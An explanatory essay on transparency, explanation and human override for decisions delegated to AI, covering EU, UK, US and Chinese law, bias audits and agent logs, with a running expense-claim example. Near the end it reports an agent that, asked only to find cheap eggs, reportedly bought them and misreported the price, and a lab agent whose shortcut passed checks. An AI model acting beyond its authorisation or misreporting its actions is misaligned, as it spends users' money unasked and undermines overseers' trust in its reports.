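# Transparency, explanation and the right to override as safeguards for decisions delegated to AI

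## What are transparency, explanation and override, and why are they proposed?

Lawmakers, philosophers and engineers commonly propose transparency, explanation and override as safeguards for decisions delegated to AI. A decision is delegated when a person or institution leaves it to an automated system, either formally or because nobody reviews the output in practice. Some of these decisions are scores or recommendations, such as those from software a landlord uses to screen tenants. Others are now made by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or payments.

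Suppose a finance manager delegates the screening of expense claims to such an agent. For each claim, the agent reads the receipt, compares it with the travel policy, and either pays the employee or rejects the claim. An employee who travelled from 3 to 5 March submits a hotel bill dated 04/03. The agent reads the date in the American order, as 3 April, and rejects the bill because that date falls outside the trip.

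Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, how it works in general, and what it has done. Here the company would tell staff that an agent screens their claims, publish the rules it applies, and keep a readable log of payments and refusals. Explanation is an account of why the system made a particular decision, such as a note to the employee that the bill's date fell outside the trip. Override is a person's power to stop, change or reverse the system's decisions. For example, the manager could pay the refused bill or switch the agent off.

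Philosophers of technology use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish seeing into a system from seeing through it. People see into a system when they can inspect its data, rules and workings, and only this kind of transparency counts as the safeguard. They see through a tool when they stop noticing it and attend only to the task, as a fluent writer does with a pen. An expense agent that runs smoothly for six months becomes transparent in this second sense, and the manager then has less reason to open the log.

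People also often confuse a general account of a system, such as a page on how the agent treats dates, with an account of a single decision, such as the reason it refused this bill. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, separates the two, following a distinction from legal scholarship. One popular way to explain a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In this case, the agent would have paid the bill if it had carried a date from 3 to 5 March. The employee can spot the mistake at once, since the bill does carry such a date. That works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what really produced the decision.

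Override varies in strength. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch. With a gate, the agent can neither pay nor refuse a claim until the manager approves, so the claim waits if the manager does nothing. With a switch, the agent's decision stands unless the manager steps in. Baum and Laux point out that requiring approval does not ensure oversight, because a person may click "approve" every time without real judgment (rubber-stamping). People can also set limits beforehand, such as a ceiling of €500 per payment, but these apply only to later decisions and cannot reverse a refusal the agent has already made.

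### The user and the affected person

The finance manager is the user, the person who hands over the task and may take it back. The employee is the affected person, someone the decision is about, who did not choose the agent and may not know it exists. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. A reviewer is anyone the company assigns to check the agent's decisions, and in a small firm that will also be the manager.

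A user's relationship to an AI agent is roughly that of a boss to a subordinate. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* starts from theories of organisations, in which people who delegate gain expertise but lose some direct control. Mateescu argues that delegation to an agent stays legitimate only if users authorise it, can revoke it, keep it within bounds, can reconstruct what the agent did and why, can interrupt or reverse the agent's actions, and keep the skill to supervise the agent. The worry about skill comes from what Mateescu calls background delegation. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Actions can book restaurants and buy tickets while the user does something else.

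The employee has no authority to revoke, but she can object by asking for a human to review the case, explaining her side, and demanding a different result. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) warns that this right becomes effectively meaningless for people who cannot get the information they need to use it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability by that information, which must give a layperson a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. Contesting therefore concerns a decision that already stands, unlike advice on how to succeed next time. It is harder when a human makes the final decision based on a machine's recommendation, because the affected person must also work out how the human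 interpreted that recommendation.

The manager and the employee also see different evidence. The manager can see thousands of claims, the refusal rate and the log, but can't tell whether a particular guest stayed at a particular hotel. The employee knows that, but sees only one refusal and can't tell whether the agent misreads every European date. Writers on the subject have nonetheless thought mostly about the user. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, notes that a survey of more than 100 texts on explainable AI found twenty-eight aims for it, and that helping affected people to influence outcomes was not among them. Sometimes one person is in both positions, as when someone's own agent books the wrong flight.

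### Why people want these safeguards

Of the reasons for these safeguards, philosophers have developed respect for autonomy in the most detail. Rubel, Castro and Pham base their argument on two background checks in the United States. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a ChoicePoint report wrongly listed a drug charge against her that belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint had enough data to tell the two women apart, but its "instant" product did not use it. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex screened him with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. Mikhail had no conviction, but the manager turned him down without knowing any more about the supposed record than Arroyo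 did.

Rubel and colleagues see an informational wrong separate from the lost job and the lost home, and they trace it to two capacities. Practical agency is the ability to act effectively according to one's values. It gives a person a claim to information when a system has restricted what she can do and heavily affects an important part of her life, and the information would let her correct or soften the effect. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is supposed to judge things for which she is responsible, such as crimes. Cognitive agency is the ability to make sense of one's situation and decide what to think of it. It supports a claim to information even when it is too late to act. Arroyo had reason to learn that an automated check had kept her son out, and that the check did not take his condition into account, whether or not she could still get him the tenancy. Rubel and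 colleagues add a distinct claim to correct false data. Without it, Taylor could have learned exactly which error was losing her jobs but would have had no claim to correct it.

Most people will never use such information, and supplying it costs money. Rubel and colleagues accept both points but reply that doctors owe patients an explanation of their treatment even though few refuse it. People's claims to the information can also be outweighed when it is expensive to supply and little is at stake. That seems right for a decision about a parking permit, but much harder to accept for one about a tenancy.

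Vaassen argues that an opaque algorithm can obstruct people in shaping their lives even without making errors, because it hides how they could affect the outcome. Vaassen's example is GOV-1, an imaginary algorithm that picks candidates for every government job more reliably than any rival. People trust it, can appeal to another system, and can hold the government to account for its mistakes, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government career therefore cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether to give up her place in the student union for an extra mathematics credit.

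Critics of transparency requirements argue that nobody asks a hiring committee to report the state of its neurons, so AI should not face a stricter standard. Vaassen agrees that the standard should be the same, but argues that a secretive committee also wrongs the student, who in both cases needs to know the robust pattern linking inputs to outcomes. Transparency also has drawbacks that are harder to dismiss. If students learn that GOV-1 rewards debate club membership, they will join for the credit, and membership will no longer indicate much about them. Learning that attending an expensive university helps is most useful to applicants who can afford one. Experts who must justify their decisions to laypeople may stop using good reasons that laypeople cannot follow.

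*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues on a different ground, fair procedure, that people deserve the chance to present evidence about a decision that harms them. It does not claim that this improves outcomes. It also argues that the field conflates why a system made a decision with whether the decision was correct. An honest explanation of why can leave the employee with no way to show that her hotel bill was valid.

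Accountability concerns the people behind the system. Binns (2017) holds that decision-makers owe the people they decide about a justification for the system's outputs, and draws on the democratic ideal of public reason for the principles that justification may appeal to. Someone must also answer for the result, which is one reason to name a reviewer. But blaming reviewers for harm they cannot prevent is unfair to them and helps no one else. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe an "illusion of human control" in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing so.

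The remaining and simplest reason is that systems make mistakes and someone should correct them. This reason is harder to satisfy than the others. A clear, courteous explanation may be enough to respect the employee's autonomy even if the decision stands, but it does not correct the error until she gets her money.

### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

For a person to correct the agent's mistake about the hotel bill, five things have to happen in order.

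1. Someone learns of the decision. The employee receives a notice, or the manager comes across the refusal in the log.
2. That person understands it. The notice gives the date as the reason, where "policy violation" would have left her guessing.
3. That person judges it wrong. The employee looks at the bill and sees the fourth of March.
4. That person has the power to act, or can reach someone who has.
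5. Someone uses that power in time, before her card payment falls due.

These steps put into sequence the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets for the person in charge. That person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone monitoring a fleet of driverless cars may have a working stop button and full information but still fail because the job is too dull for any normal person to stay attentive.

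Correction failed at different points in the background check cases. Taylor learned of the false charge, understood it and knew it was wrong, but had no power to change the record. ChoicePoint replied that it could not alter its sources, and another company, PublicData.com, had a policy of never modifying records after a complaint. Arroyo knew about the refusal but could not understand it, so she had nothing to rebut. Correction can also fail at the very start, as when the expense agent pays a claim twice and the employee has little motive to complain. Agents also make unasked decisions, which are choices within a task that they make without instruction or consulting the user, such as which day's exchange rate to apply. People cannot contest these choices if they don't know about them.

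One weak step is enough to leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of correcting an error is then 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so roughly four errors in ten remain even though every step works well. If people notice only one error in ten and the other steps stay the same, the chance of correction falls to about 6.6 per cent. Perfect explanations, which would make the second step certain to succeed, would raise it only to about 7.3 per cent. If any step never succeeds, no errors are corrected.

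Transparency mainly serves the first step, explanation the second and partly the third, and override the fourth. None of them supplies sound judgment or the time to act. This is the basic case for calling the three necessary but insufficient. A safeguard is necessary if correction cannot happen without it, and sufficient if correction follows once it is in place. Baum and Laux similarly say that human oversight requires a person who is in the right position in the process and has the capacity, information and authority to use that position effectively.

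"Necessary" applies at most to corrections made by a person looking at a single decision. An auditor who searches the accounts for double payments can recover the money without an explanation of any of them, and GOV-1's applicants can appeal to a second system that has no information about how the first one works. Explanation therefore looks less strictly necessary than the power to change the outcome. "Insufficient" has to mean more than that some errors go uncaught, which is true of every safeguard. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and ask whether oversight is effective enough for its context. For example, a company can tolerate a few misread hotel bills more easily than a tenant can tolerate one false criminal record.

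Judging that a decision is wrong is the step most exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias erodes users' ability to control a system meaningfully. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the manager overlooks a double payment that raised no alert. In a commission error, people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the manager confirms the refusal with the hotel bill open on the screen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak if the person never consults the contrary evidence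 and strong if the person considers it but still defers to the machine. It treats the weak form as closer to negligence and the strong form as misplaced trust. In both forms, the evidence must have been within practical reach. A reviewer with four hundred claims to clear before lunch may approve as many bad decisions as a biased one, but Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute that to an unreasonable workload, and such a reviewer cannot be more vigilant.

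## What does the law require today?

European Union law provides all three safeguards, but to different parties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives the affected person information and a limited right to human review. The AI Act of 2024 mostly gives safeguards to the deployer and the reviewer the deployer appoints. Other jurisdictions impose similar duties in different combinations, and nearly all of these laws are designed for cases in which an institution makes decisions about somebody else.

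### The GDPR and "solely automated" decisions

The GDPR's transparency duties are in Articles 13, 14 and 15. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as a background-check company does, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must tell her so and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences for her. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 usually come before the decision, so they can give only a general account, but she can make a request under Article 15 afterwards. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, relies on the Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which held that Article 15 includes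 a right to an explanation of the particular result.

The right to override comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

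Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank clerk really weighs a loan application and only consults a score, neither Article 22 nor the specific duty to explain the logic applies. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a rubber-stamped decision still counts as solely automated. But the applicant gets the same refusal letter either way and has little means of finding out what the clerk did.

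Until December 2023, credit agencies could also argue that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice then rejected that argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), where it had been made by SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

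The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter a contract, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores, while SCHUFA would owe nothing under Article 22.

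The reasoning also applies outside credit. If a European landlord had rejected Mikhail Arroyo because of a report that said only "disqualifying record", the report itself could have counted as the decision, and the company that produced it would have owed him information. It's less clear whether the same holds when a landlord follows such reports seven times in ten. The Court gave no threshold, so national courts have to judge how strongly a landlord must rely on a report before it counts as the decision.

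It is debatable whether Article 22 helps the employee with the hotel bill. No human looked at her claim, and the refusal concerns money her employer may owe her under her contract. The company would reply that one late reimbursement is too small to count.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies its heavier duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex III does not obviously cover a private landlord's criminal-record check or an agent that processes expense claims.

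Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the four provisions that matter most here. Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical means of explaining its output. Article 13 does not entitle a person rejected by the system to see these instructions.

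Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
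5. intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. But it governs what the provider builds, and a provider can comply with a system whose overseers never disagree with its output. The article goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so human approval is required rather than just possible. The law may waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

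Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is in use. This last duty is broader than the GDPR's because it applies even when a human makes the final decision.

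Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure) affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so BEUC interprets it as not applying whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that interpretation, Article 86 mainly covers decisions that a human made on a machine's recommendation, because the GDPR's right is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

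The right to an explanation under Article 86 is limited. A rejected job applicant who gets an explanation cannot use Article 86 to demand that anyone reconsider the decision. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not require it to reopen her case. Article 86 also sets no deadline for providing an explanation. BEUC wants Commission guidelines that would have deployers explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain provisions, including Article 26 but not Article 86, so penalties for withholding an explanation depend on each member state's rules.

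| Provision | Safeguard | Who must act | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Transparency | Organisation that controls the data | Affected person, without asking |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Transparency and explanation | Organisation that controls the data | Affected person, on request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Override, through human review | Organisation that controls the data | Affected person, if the decision was solely automated |
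| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency | Provider | Deployer |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Override | Provider | Reviewer |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Override and transparency | Deployer | Reviewer, who needs authority and support; workers and affected persons, who receive notice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Deployer | Affected person |

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of these AI Act duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules on high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a few days before many of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not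 ready. The regulation also softened a duty that affects the quality of oversight. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model, so a vendor could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. Vendors update AI products constantly, so the exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives as 2 August 2030.

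The postponement did not formally change the date on which Article 86, the right to explanation, began to apply. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as shown in the Commission's online copy (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), an Austrian government consumer manual, gave the same date before the Omnibus.

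The right to an explanation may have little practical effect until December 2027. It applies only where there is a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The exemption for older systems could also limit the right, because it applies to the whole Act, not just Chapter III, and every Annex III system now in use reached the market before the new date. A claimant can answer the first point by arguing that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list was not postponed. The exemption is harder to overcome. Until a court rules on it, someone who wants an explanation now has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was solely automated.

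### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed revising the GDPR's protection on 19 November 2025, as part of a separate, wider Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have allowed a company to rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision, so a lender that could employ loan officers would no longer have had to explain why it needed an automated system.

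Member states appear to have rejected this change early. The Council's first compromise text dropped the new structure for Article 22 and several other amendments to the GDPR, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change. Barczentewicz (2026) criticises the Council's decision in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complaining that the reform now leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings made it necessary.

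None of this is final. The Council's presidency sent member states a revised text on 27 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, and the Parliament must agree to any final text. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects a deal on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027. For now, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

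### Britain, the United States and China

The United Kingdom has made roughly the change the Commission wanted. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new articles, which took effect in February 2026 and removed most of the presumption against solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone on most legal grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement, a threshold that the GDPR leaves to guidelines and courts.

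California's privacy regulator took the definition further. Its rules on automated decision-making technology came into force on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business is exempt only if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached their result, and in many cases let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Opting out is a form of override that the affected person uses before any decision is made, so she doesn't have to spot an error.

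Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, had the broadest trigger of the American texts. It applied when an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, whether or not a human was involved. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Catherine Taylor could have used the right of correction. But the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers took up a replacement during the 2026 session, so the original text is more useful as an example of how to design such a law than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

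In China, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The law's text puts explanation and override in a single article, while the GDPR spreads them across several. The law predates today's AI agents and has no separate provision for them.

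### The gap for personal agents

All these laws fit decisions by a bank, an employer or a public office much better than they fit mistakes by a person's own AI agent, such as booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong day.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional activity, and a separate clause exempts such users from deployers' obligations. This is sensible in that people should not have to appoint a trained overseer when an agent books their holiday. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 is a right against the deployer, so the owner of a personal agent has nobody to claim an explanation from. Articles 13 and 14 bind the company that built the agent only if the agent is high-risk. A general assistant that shops and books travel ordinarily is not, so those articles do not require it to have a stop button or usable instructions,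 let alone to ask before it pays.

Some duties do apply to the agent's provider. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the Omnibus left this requirement in place for systems that interact directly with people. The requirement is more useful to the restaurant employee who takes the agent's call than to the user who sent the agent. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, but it still binds companies that process the user's data in providing the service. The user can ask such a company under Article 15 for the personal data it holds about her, which may include records of what the agent did. She probably could not contest the agent's choice of flight under Article 22, because that article was written for decisions an organisation makes about a person, and the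 agent was acting on her behalf.

An institution's duties stay the same when it deals with a user's personal agent. If the agent applies for a loan and the bank's software rejects the application, the bank owes the user everything it would have owed her if she had filled in the form herself. The exemption for personal use does not cover a finance manager who uses an agent at work.

Personal use can also affect outsiders. A parent might ask an agent to choose among twenty babysitters, and the agent might reject one because it confused her with someone else. An employer that filtered applicants this way would be using AI for recruitment, which is an Annex III purpose. But the parent is probably not a deployer, so the babysitter has no right under the AI Act to an explanation or even to be told that an agent was involved. California's rules bind businesses, and China's law exempts personal and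 family affairs, so neither would help her. She and the traveller with the wrong ticket are left with general law on contracts, consumer protection and liability, plus whatever controls the agent's provider chose to build.

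## What does disclosure of an automated system reveal, and to whom?

An organisation can disclose that it uses an automated system, the system's code or trained model, measurements of its performance, or a log of its actions. These disclosures are useful to different people. An auditor might want both the expense agent's code and the share of valid claims it refuses, but these would be nearly useless to the employee with the misread hotel bill.

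### The fact that a system is in use

People often do not know that a machine made a decision. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible AI engineering, describes a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62 per cent of Facebook users did not know that the company selected the posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends were deliberately leaving them out. Learning about the selection did not change how satisfied they were with Facebook, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. The chapter also mentions hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding many applicants for their own vacancies.

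Such a notice corrects a false belief about who or what made the decision and gives an affected person a reason to ask questions, but it does not help her understand the decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines Canada's system for sorting visa applications, argues that people who cannot see how such a system works build "folk theories" about it from partial information, prior beliefs and what others in their position tell them. An applicant who acts on her theory could spend months fixing the wrong part of her application if her theory is wrong.

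### The code or the model

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*, discussed in DataEthics' *New article*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the expertise to read code. Machine learning systems also use so much data and have so many interacting parts that even an expert with full access may be unable to follow how they get from input to output. Publishing the code ends the secrecy, and people who cannot read it can hire someone who can, but neither remedy does much to make systems of this scale easier to follow.

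*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. With machine learning, the code contains the learning method, but the rule the system applies comes from the data. If the expense agent had learned from past claims, its code would not contain a line about reading 04/03 as 3 April.

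People can read and understand a rule and still not know whether it was applied to them. Kroll and colleagues use the example of a lottery, such as the one the United States uses to allocate some visas. Suppose the published program gives each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. An official could run it repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, then announce only that run. The code would not reveal this, because nobody can reproduce the result of an honest draw either.

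Some systems also update their rules after every decision, so a disclosed version is obsolete before anyone has analysed it. Some secrecy is also reasonable, to protect privacy as well as to stop people gaming a published rule. A lender, for example, cannot publish its applicants' finances to prove that it treated them alike.

Kroll and colleagues wanted designers to build systems that can prove certain facts without full disclosure. An agency would make a cryptographic commitment to its rule before it knows who will apply. The commitment works like a sealed envelope whose contents the agency cannot later swap. After each decision, the agency would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule produced the result but does not reveal the rule or the applicant's data. Any random numbers would come from a source that no interested party controls. Together,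 these steps would establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

They do not establish that the rule is a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. An expense agent that misread every European date in the same way would pass. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) similarly objects that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. If a firm has rarely promoted women, a tool that learns from its promotion records can reproduce that pattern while following its rule faithfully in each case. Detecting this requires looking at the outcomes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, efforts to open up governments' algorithms have also moved away from code and data, partly because open-government rules informed people poorly.

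In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal and reject the assumption that someone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) brings together several of these limitations: people cannot hold a changing system still to observe it, visibility can harm those it exposes, and disclosure can create false confidence about systems too complex for anyone to understand. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that organisations can use disclosure to shift the burden of checking onto users, including those with no training for it.

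People who can see what a system records about them may still be unable to change it, and better disclosure does not easily fix that. Catherine Taylor knew which false charge was keeping her from getting jobs, but she could not get ChoicePoint to remove it. Her case is a reason to go beyond transparency but does not support secrecy, since she would have been worse off if she had never seen the report.

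### Measured performance and New York City's Local Law 144

Auditors can use performance figures without reading the system's code, because they only have to compare its inputs with its outputs. The figures can reveal a pattern across thousands of people that no single applicant could detect, but they cannot show whether the decision about a particular applicant was wrong.

New York City has the best-studied disclosure duty of this type. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In American discrimination practice, a ratio below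 0.8 is grounds for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and still comply.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor must test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the ten top scorers, no woman gets an interview.

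*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what applicants could find. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for disclosures by 391 employers, spending up to thirty minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send after someone applies.

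The study explicitly does not conclude that some 95 per cent of these employers were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may not use such a tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have emailed its notices or put them where the students did not look. It may also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and decided not to publish the result.

Above all, the employer may have decided that its tool is out of scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two firms could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. (The word "solely" in the GDPR creates much the same problem.) Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions,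 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot count breaches, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

Employers also have a reason not to post their audits. The fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit over a bad impact ratio could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. The posted reports probably show better ratios than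 the market as a whole, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results.

The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding a report, and none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these disclosures.

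### Agent logs and identifiers

A log can show how a system reached a result, which can reveal a faulty method even when the result looks fine. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass. The team discovered only by going through the agent's steps that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

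Reading such logs takes time that most users don't have. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check an answer of two city names. If each of four hundred expense claims left a log of that length, the finance manager would have about 2.9 million words to read.

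The records of an agent's work are long, and Passi and Singh note that they are also scattered across its plans, its calls to other software, its memory and the material it was working from at the time. Someone who pieces all this together may learn what the agent did and still not know why it relaxed a constraint or relied on one source over another. Asking the agent for a summary is quicker, but somebody has to check the summary against better evidence, such as a card statement if the agent spent money. In an example from Ruchika Joshi's *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (2025), OpenAI's Operator agent was asked only to find a shop with cheap eggs, but reportedly bought a dozen for $31 and then misreported the price.

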